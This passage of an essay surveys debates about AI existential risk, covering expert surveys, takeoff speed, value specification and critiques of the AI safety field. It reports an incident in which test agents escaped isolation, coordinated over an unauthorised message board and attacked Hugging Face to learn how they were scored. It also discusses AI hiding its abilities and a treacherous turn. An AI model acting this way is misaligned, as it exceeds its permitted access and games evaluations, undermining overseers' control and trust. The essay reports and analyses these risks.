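The car example is a small version of Russell's problem, and Dietterich and Horvitz said that many stories about runaway superintelligence were variations on it. They proposed a machine that works out what people intend and stops to ask when unsure. They also wanted computer scientists to study how people might lose control of AI, however slight and remote that danger seemed. So they disagreed with Russell less about what to study than about how much of it to do first.

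Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, thought the fear did harm by directing attention to the wrong place. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the talk that started the discussion Russell joined, he imagined somebody inventing a cheap assassination drone that anyone could print at home. He argued that it would make no difference to the victims whether teenagers or an AI sent the drones out, and that society would have to control the drones in either case. He thought technologists preferred to dream about algorithms because controlling drones involves politics.

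He also described belief in superintelligence as a religion, with an end of days, an all-powerful being, and the owners of the largest computers as its priests. He gave the example of translation programs, which learned from the work of human translators who got nothing for it. He argued that calling such a program an artificial mind hid the people whose work it used.

Lanier's drone example is persuasive for weapons people already know about, but less so for a machine that can look for weapons nobody has thought of, which is what Bostrom feared. Police can also catch or deter teenagers, so it matters who sends the drones. His complaint about the translators is a good one, even if superintelligence is dangerous. None of the critics showed that concern about extinction had taken money or attention from jobs or privacy. The open letter, at least, called for work on both.

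### The fear of another winter

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was more worried that exaggeration would harm AI research. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked him how far AI would go, and he said intelligent machines were clearly a matter of time. But he doubted that progress would stay exponential, since such growth usually meets a limit and levels off.

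An "AI winter" is a period when funding collapses because the field has failed to deliver what it promised. LeCun blamed past winters on such promises in an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, and he had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Lanier agreed that this cycle of hype and collapse ruined careers and companies. Stories of superintelligence might frighten the public, but they also suggested that the technology was nearly ready, so investors could be disappointed again.

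A claim's effect on a field's funding has no bearing on whether it is true. Bostrom could also reply that he had not promised anything soon. Still, LeCun's worry explains why the letter's mild wording was useful. It let researchers support safety work without telling the public that either disaster or human-level AI was close.

### What 170 respondents said

Each side claimed to speak for the people who understood AI. The best evidence of what those people thought came from a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom had carried out in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked people to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad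 (existential catastrophe)". The dates below are medians and the last column is an average.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
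| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Other versions of these figures are unreliable. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the same dates for the most-cited authors as for the whole sample, and the survey's own website, PT-AI, lists percentages for the five outcomes that add up to 110.

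The overall 18 per cent mostly reflects who replied. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The other two groups, whose members mainly did technical work, gave a combined average of about 7 per cent. That is still a startling probability for an existential catastrophe, though a few very worried people could have raised the average. It is far below the near-certainty expressed in some forum posts. The most-cited authors put the probability of good outcomes at 60 per cent and of bad ones, including catastrophe, at 21 per cent.

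These authors did not expect a sudden takeoff either. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions was 5 per cent within two years of reaching the human level, and 50 per cent within thirty years. The median estimates from people at the AGI conferences were 15 and 90 per cent.

The dates weaken the comparison with Mars, because the typical answer from the most-cited group put a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI only nine years after Ng's interview. But seven in ten people in that group did not answer, and those who thought the question silly had the least reason to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, and got three answers. They found no sign that those who had not replied expected AI later, but three replies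 are too few to settle the question. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". For the 90 per cent date, 28 respondents did so, and the true median is therefore probably later than 2075.

Researchers had disagreed about the danger for decades. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

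Etzioni ran his own survey in 2016 to show that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5 per cent of 80 respondents expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. The first answer was consistent with the views of most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's book was influential because of its argument, and that Etzioni had not addressed that argument.

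### Scott Alexander's list

In May 2015 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote an article asking what "actual AI researchers" thought, since Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. The researchers he quoted included Michael Littman, who had answered "epsilon" to Kruel. Littman now said that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic, according to *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015).

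Alexander thought journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, and he published his own list of researchers in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex. He included only eminent researchers who had made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". The list named ten living scientists, as well as Turing and Good. Two days later, Krakovna (2015) recommended it to the Future of Life Institute's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

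The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it can't show how many were, because Alexander chose people for their opinions. A reader made this point by comparing them to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander answered that if researchers are too biased to trust and everyone else is too ignorant, there is nobody left to believe. That is a good reply to someone who uses both excuses, but it doesn't make the list a representative sample. At least five of the ten (Omohundro, Legg, Hutter, Schmidhuber and Shanahan) had also taken part in the community's debates for years.

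The "and/or" in his criteria allowed him to include people with some unexpected views. Hans Moravec expected robots to replace people and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn from reward, thought that trying to enslave superintelligent machines would make them adversaries. David McAllester feared an "incredibly dangerous" singularity but thought early AGI would be safe and a good test bed, which is nearly the opposite of the forums' premise that there would be only one attempt.

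Alexander's larger claim was that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed. Both, he wrote, thought that a few bright people should start working on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. He had some good evidence. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising deserved thought and precautions, and Horvitz had said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was low. Ng later told Fortune (2016) that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to serve on one.

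They agreed because the proposal was modest. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two can both want a few people to work on it, but they will disagree about how many people, how soon, and whether to keep building more capable machines in the meantime. Although Alexander had found that the dispute hardly existed, he acknowledged very serious differences over urgency. He thought they mostly came down to whether a hard takeoff was likely, the same question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. He also complained that few researchers with opinions on the subject seemed to understand the possibility of a hard takeoff.

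### A new laboratory

On 11 December 2015, Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, had signed the open letter while at Google. The founders wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

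An AI can be dangerous because of how it is built or how it is used. OpenAI's founders proposed to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible and to encourage their researchers to publish, which would make it harder for one company to keep a powerful AI to itself. Publishing does much less to prevent harm from a badly specified objective, because it lets more people build the machine, and some of them will be careless. A decade earlier, Yudkowsky and his collaborators had chosen instead to keep most of their mathematics private.

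## How the early claims compare with the AI built since 2015

In 2015 no AI system existed that could be used to test the forums' predictions. By late 2026 several companies had AI systems that could write large programs, carry out research and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of the early predictions now look right, and others were plainly wrong. The central one, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, is untested because nobody has built a superintelligence.

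### Trained networks instead of handwritten code

In his debates with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the first AGI with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would have some deep insights, write a program clever enough to reprogram itself, and set off an intelligence explosion.

The leading AI systems of the 2020s were built differently. Engineers set up a network of simulated neurons with billions of adjustable numbers and give it an enormous amount of text. The network predicts what comes next, and a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a large language model, which can answer questions and write in many styles. Further training rewards the answers people prefer. The engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody writes the rules the finished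 network follows.

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) examined why Yudkowsky had expected so little computing power to be enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that a short program can still need a great deal of computing power to run. Ten million lines of code might be enough to train a network that can do whatever a given person can, but computing power could still be the limiting factor.

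Yudkowsky was mistaken about how AI would be built. Hanson came closer, because he had argued that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more than a few insights. But he had also praised Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He also expected engineers to copy human brains before they could build AI in other ways, whereas language models came first.

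The mistake does not necessarily make the danger smaller. In a later forum discussion, one defender of MIRI's position called deep learning a large step in the wrong direction for safety, because the systems it produces are so hard to understand. Another reader objected that engineers can read and change every number in a network, which they cannot do with a brain. A third answered that engineers can read the numbers without knowing how they produce an answer. In 2008 Yudkowsky had warned about researchers who accumulate working methods without understanding why they work, and that warning fits trained networks better than his story of an AI in a basement does.

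### Gradual progress, so far

Paul Christiano, who had taken part in the Singularity Institute's 2012 workshop, became the main defender of gradual takeoff after Hanson. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in late 2021, and Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which doubles about every 25 years, or grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. He predicted that output would double over a four-year period, growing by 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled in a single year. That would leave a period when AI was obviously changing the world and people could still respond. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

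Christiano's main reason was that if a simple change would make a product ten times better, some company will already have made it, so few large gains remain for one project to find. Yudkowsky cited the jump from chimpanzees to humans as a counterexample. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are constantly trying to make their systems useful.

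Yudkowsky also doubted that progress that looked smooth on a graph would feel smooth to people living through it. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, and the rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything. Christiano's four-year doubling might also never appear in the statistics, even if he was right about the technology, because regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until late and a clever AI could hide its abilities.

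Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, since both expected steady growth until the point where Yudkowsky expected everyone to die. They settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Alexander had told readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky's view if this happened. That advice is about right, because Christiano had not called it impossible.

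AI progress up to 2026 has been closer to what gradualists predicted. Companies sold each generation of models before they built the next, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed close enough to one another that none could dictate to the others. The expectation that one small project would go suddenly from obscurity to overwhelming power was mistaken, at least up to the level AI has reached.

Some of the sceptics' claims have held up worse. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must improve its most capable systems more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which describes a meeting of AI researchers that October, reports that it has become very hard to find a concrete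 task they would confidently say AI won't do soon.

### When AI does the research

The most important part of the foom argument was about what happens once AI improves AI. AI has begun to do this, and it does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) include papers on how to measure this automation and on whether it might trigger an intelligence explosion.

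The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks AI will not sustain its own improvement soon. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. One system repeatedly rewrites its own programming tools and keeps the changes that score well on tests. Another, AlphaEvolve, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But people still supply the objectives, and he sees nothing like a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals, where biologists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

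Klainerman also argues that great discoveries change the framework in which people work, and asks what score a machine could have maximised to arrive at calculus or the theory of evolution. He holds to this even though OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with as many as 10,000 AI agents working together. He thinks proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and the concepts matter more.

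He may be right about concepts, but an intelligence explosion might not require a conceptual advance like calculus. Much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and keeping what works, which machines do well. His case is stronger against an explosion that continues indefinitely than against a few years of very fast progress.

How fast depends on the work that AI cannot yet do. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI does its share of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed:

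| Share of the research done by AI | Research goes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

The share can rise steadily while the speed increases sharply near the end, so Christiano could be right about the first column and Yudkowsky about the second. Real research also has to wait for experiments and computer chips, which would reduce the larger figures. An intelligence explosion is therefore untested, and a record of gradual progress made mostly by human researchers is weak evidence about how progress would go once humans no longer do most of the research.

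Christiano does not find gradual progress reassuring. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Does a machine that understands us solve the problem?

Yudkowsky illustrated the complexity of human wishes with a genie. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the genie throws her out. If asked for a rescue plan in 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 would have written one meant to keep the mother alive, without being told that she should survive.

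Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, argued that MIRI should therefore think alignment easier than it once had. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), separated three achievements that people often confuse:

- **Understanding.** The AI knows what people value, but may keep it to itself or lie about it.
- **Specification.** People have something they can consult, which tells them how good or bad an outcome is about as well as an ordinary person could.
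- **Motivation.** The AI acts on those values.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble with the first. He claimed that its researchers had described the second and third as hard, and that GPT-4 had largely achieved the second. As evidence, he cited a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Soares had also said in a 2017 talk that the broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, was a fairly realistic picture of AI.

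Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of people's wishes mattered because a complicated thing is harder to put into a machine's preferences than a simple one, even if the machine knows all about it. Barnett replied that he had explicitly said he was not making the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

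Another reader clarified the disagreement. If human values are complicated, nobody will get them into a machine by luck, but a programmer can now point to them with a very short instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good. A critic replied that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the machine that is deciding.

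Barnett was right about one important part of the history. The forums mostly expected a machine to learn to understand people at about the time it became too powerful to correct. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had predicted such good language ability so early. The forums' mistake weakens the smiling-faces example, in which engineers had to lock in a machine's values while its idea of happiness was still crude.

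But a judge as good as an ordinary person may not be good enough for a machine that searches for the highest score. Suppose the judge misjudges one plan in 1,000. A person who considers ten plans will rarely meet an error, but a machine that considers a million will meet about 1,000 and may well choose the plan the judge overrates most. Vojta Kovarik, a contributor to the thread, thought that current models do care about human preferences in some sense, and that the open question was whether they would continue to under far more pressure. He suggested that a practical sign of success would be a model that users could not talk out of its rules.

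The distinction between knowing and caring, which Yudkowsky made in 2008, therefore survives. Whether engineers can make a superintelligence care is untested.

### How chat systems became agents

Karnofsky proposed in 2012 that advanced AI could be a tool that shows the user a plan and leaves any action to people. The first popular chat systems were close to this idea, since they answered when somebody asked and then stopped.

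A simple program can turn a language model into an agent. The program gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. It carries out the reply as a command, perhaps by running code or opening a web page, then gives the model the result and prompts it again. A commenter on Barnett's post noted that in early systems of this kind, the agency came from the repetition and the surrounding program, since the model by itself only predicts text. Companies later trained models to do well at long series of such steps.

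Karnofsky was right that useful AI could arrive as a tool, and people learned a lot from it in that form. His critics correctly expected that users would let the software act for itself, and by 2026 companies were running thousands of agents at a time.

### Breaking out to see the score

Omohundro predicted that a capable system would take steps nobody had asked for, because those steps help with almost any goal. The clearest case so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models.

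METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August after an investigation that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. No human directed the individual steps. The incident was serious enough that an expert strategy for Europe, described in *Who Can Say No?*, made resilience to AI crises an urgent objective.

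This bears out the general expectation. The agents were trying to get a good result, so they obtained information about the scoring that would help. Their behavior also supports the doubt, going back to Vinge, about relying on confinement.

This behavior is far from enough to support the predictions of human extinction. The agents had been assigned to break into computers, so breaking into one more was a smaller departure from their task than it would have been for an accounting program. They were trying to get a test result, and METR found no sign that they wanted to harm anyone or stay switched on forever. People also discovered what had happened, investigated it and could change the next system, which forum users had said would be impossible after a superintelligence failed. No one has tested whether people would have that chance with a much more capable system.

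The incident counts against one version of the treacherous turn, in which nothing goes wrong in public until it is too late, because machines are already misbehaving where people can see it. If later machines stop misbehaving in public, though, they may only have learned to avoid being noticed.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best do so with dignity. Garfinkel thought many people, especially newcomers, were frightened by this conclusion simply because Yudkowsky held it, so he wrote his critique two months later.

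Garfinkel collected examples of dramatic predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team would build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could. When Hanson pressed him on takeoff speed, Yudkowsky conceded that output might grow by about twenty orders of magnitude in a week, but only once an AI had nanotechnology and after years of work to reach the critical point.

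Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated the case for extinction as nearly decisive in the early 2010s, when it still depended on a sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky had not established. Garfinkel put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He acknowledged that he had selected Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

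The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who says something new will have a mixed record, while people who never make large claims avoid large mistakes. He thought readers should learn from a pioneer which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky had been better at identifying them than almost anyone. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and suggested correcting for it.

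Another researcher, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the exact probability sometimes matters a great deal. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly engineered disease helps in only one future in 10,000, so a donor should spend almost nothing on it. If the probability is 50 per cent, prevention is still worth half as much as it would be without the risk from AI.

In a later comment, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly defended his main conclusion, that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers. He also said he might have left out one of his examples. But he stood by the pattern he had described, and added that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because they were too confident before there was enough evidence.

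Yudkowsky's forecasts of mechanisms and dates were often poor, but his broad claim that AI would become powerful and hard to control has held up better than the confident dismissals of it. That record is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does little to justify a figure of 99 per cent.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares updated the argument in September 2025 with a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Instead of a program written by hand, they describe AIs that companies grow by training and do not understand. They argue that training selects for behaviour but does not determine what the system will want once it has more options, much as evolution gave a taste for energy-rich food to people, who then invented sweeteners with no calories. They conclude that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and call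 for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

The comparison with evolution fits trained networks better than it fit the programs of 2008. It still has its old weakness, which is that engineers, unlike evolution, try to choose their target.

Reviewers disagreed about the book, often over how suddenly AI would advance. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the case still needs a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to the warning but unconvinced by the book's fictional account of a takeover, which also depends on a sudden advance. The Lawfare review challenged the same premise by treating an AI's ability to overthrow humanity as an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even slow progress must at some point produce the first AI able to overthrow humanity, and that no earlier test can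 fully reproduce that situation. This is true, but gradual progress would make the last test much more like that situation, and other capable systems would be available to help.

### What researchers say about extinction

Surveys of AI researchers have grown since Müller and Bostrom's, which received 170 replies. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports how 355 machine learning researchers divided 100 per cent probability among possible outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2022 and 2023, and its *FAQ* explains the methods.

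O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Among other questions, they asked an open one about the researchers' greatest worry.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, published 2017 | 355 | about 20% | Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Median 5% |
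| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Chance of extinction or similar, in several wordings | Medians of 5% or 10% |
| University College London | over 4,000 | 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | Mostly other worries |

The median answer hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although AI improved greatly. Respondents disagreed widely, however. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one wording of the question in 2023, which also covered permanent disempowerment, produced a median of 5 per cent but an average of 16.2 per cent, because some respondents gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

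Expected dates moved much more. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Respondents in 2022 had put that date at 2060.

The London team announced its findings under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and said its survey suggested they were not. This need not contradict the other results, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The LessWrong surveys had the same problem when readers could name only the most likely disaster.

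Critics have also attacked the larger estimates, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One obvious worry is that people who fear AI may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts replied that its invitation did not mention risk, that about 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. These are good reasons to think the bias is small, but they cannot rule it out, because 85 per cent of the researchers invited never replied. If all of the non-respondents had thought the risk was zero, only about one in thirteen of the researchers invited would have put it at 5 per cent or more.

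Prominent individuals disagree even more than the surveys suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent, Christiano's is 46 per cent, and Karnofsky, who had refused to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, gives 50 per cent. The figures are hard to compare because these people do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment methods, gave a more exact estimate, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He also said his company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

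These numbers show that the argument that AI threatens human survival is no longer a fringe concern among the people who build AI, but they can't show whether it is sound, because nobody has a record of past cases to work from. In 2015 Alexander wrote that believers and sceptics alike opposed any ban on research. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

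## How scholars and critics explain the community's influence

Most LessWrong readers did not rank AI as the likeliest disaster, but people who wrote for or read the forum went on to shape a research field that now has its own grant-makers, training programmes and institutes. Some scholars attribute this influence to the institutions the community built. Others think the community carried on an older ideology. Critics also point to a few rich donors, and to companies that may gain from describing their products as dangerously powerful.

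### Forums, forecasts, prizes and careers

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied the institutions in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The researchers traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examined four activities through which the community recruits people and makes claims about AI.

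Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's activities reinforce one another. Web forums and career advice, which they treat together, bring people in. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety research on the forums. Forecasting attaches dates and probabilities to the community's worries, research papers turn its moral concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on questions it considers important. Because members now work in companies, universities and policy organizations, their ideas keep reaching the people who make decisions about AI, despite the criticism.

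Donors' announcements support much of this. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which spent Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt while the contest was open, and a note added to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* warned entrants that they would probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest, which drew 135 entries, and recommended grants of $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute later needed experts who were worried about AI for a study, it found some of them through suggestions from Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists, the same network that had supplied the money and many of the questions.

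The Future Fund did invite disagreement through its contests, saying it wanted people to test its assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues also described one community without comparing it with others, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more self-reinforcing than other fields with their own journals, prizes and career ladders, such as economics.

Timing is a harder problem for their account. They attribute the field's move into the mainstream in 2022 partly to Bankman-Fried's money, but the fund collapsed that November, and public interest grew much faster afterwards, once people had used ChatGPT. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worried about extinction as "very fringe". Applications to one training programme, MATS, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The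 community's institutions are much older than this surge in interest. Their existence explains who had answers ready when the public began to worry about AI, but improvements in AI better explain the timing of that worry.

### Safety and ethics

A second group of researchers studies harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, and usually calls its subject AI ethics. Many of them think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some safety researchers answer that demands for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on.

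Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They selected 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and then a language model. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers, linking co-authors.

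Of the collaborations counted, 83.1 per cent were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Among collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5 per cent were within safety, and among those involving ethics researchers, 68.2 per cent were within ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two groups is included in each group's total but only once in the overall total.

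The match is exact, so the calculation appears to leave out authors whose papers used terms from both lists, who made up 51 per cent of the network. One stray term in one paper could put an author in this mixed group, so its size doesn't prove that the two sides cooperate. But the 83.1 per cent describes only authors who had stayed entirely on one side, not the whole field.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors. Their better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, a modest gap.

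Roytburg and Miller's study is relevant to the complaint about attention. Their sample contained 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so neither subject had crowded out the other at these conferences, though the balance depends partly on which conferences they included. The study cannot show whether the forums caused the divide, because it begins in 2020 and leaves out forum posts.

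### Who gets to define safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the division rests on a bad definition. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice they often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, and speak as if the field were about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that determines how they apply the term.

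Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, asking which concept it would be best to have rather than which one people have now. They think the broad definition of AI safety is better because it makes researchers judge every project on its merits. A field's boundaries also influence what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments invite as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want people who study social harms to take part in conversations about AI safety.

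The proposal defines who belongs in the field, but not how to divide its budget. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could accept the definition and still want most of the money spent on preventing extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group of them dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest of their eight categories, undesirable behaviour, includes corrigibility, the subject of MIRI's off-switch paper. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering and should not be equated with existential risk. Their method favoured that conclusion, because they searched for words such as "safe" and "robust", which any engineer might use, and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. But the review shows that the forums were only one source of the field's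 technical work.

The disagreement has reached lawmakers. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 plan for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. The 2015 open letter worked in much the same way.

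### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, look to the history of ideas for an explanation. In the same month and journal as Ahmed's paper, they published an account of seven movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (meaning the LessWrong community), effective altruism and longtermism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism, a view Torres once held, as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions.

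Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the drive to build AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the people building them talk about "safety" to avoid being held responsible. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can have definite safety tests.

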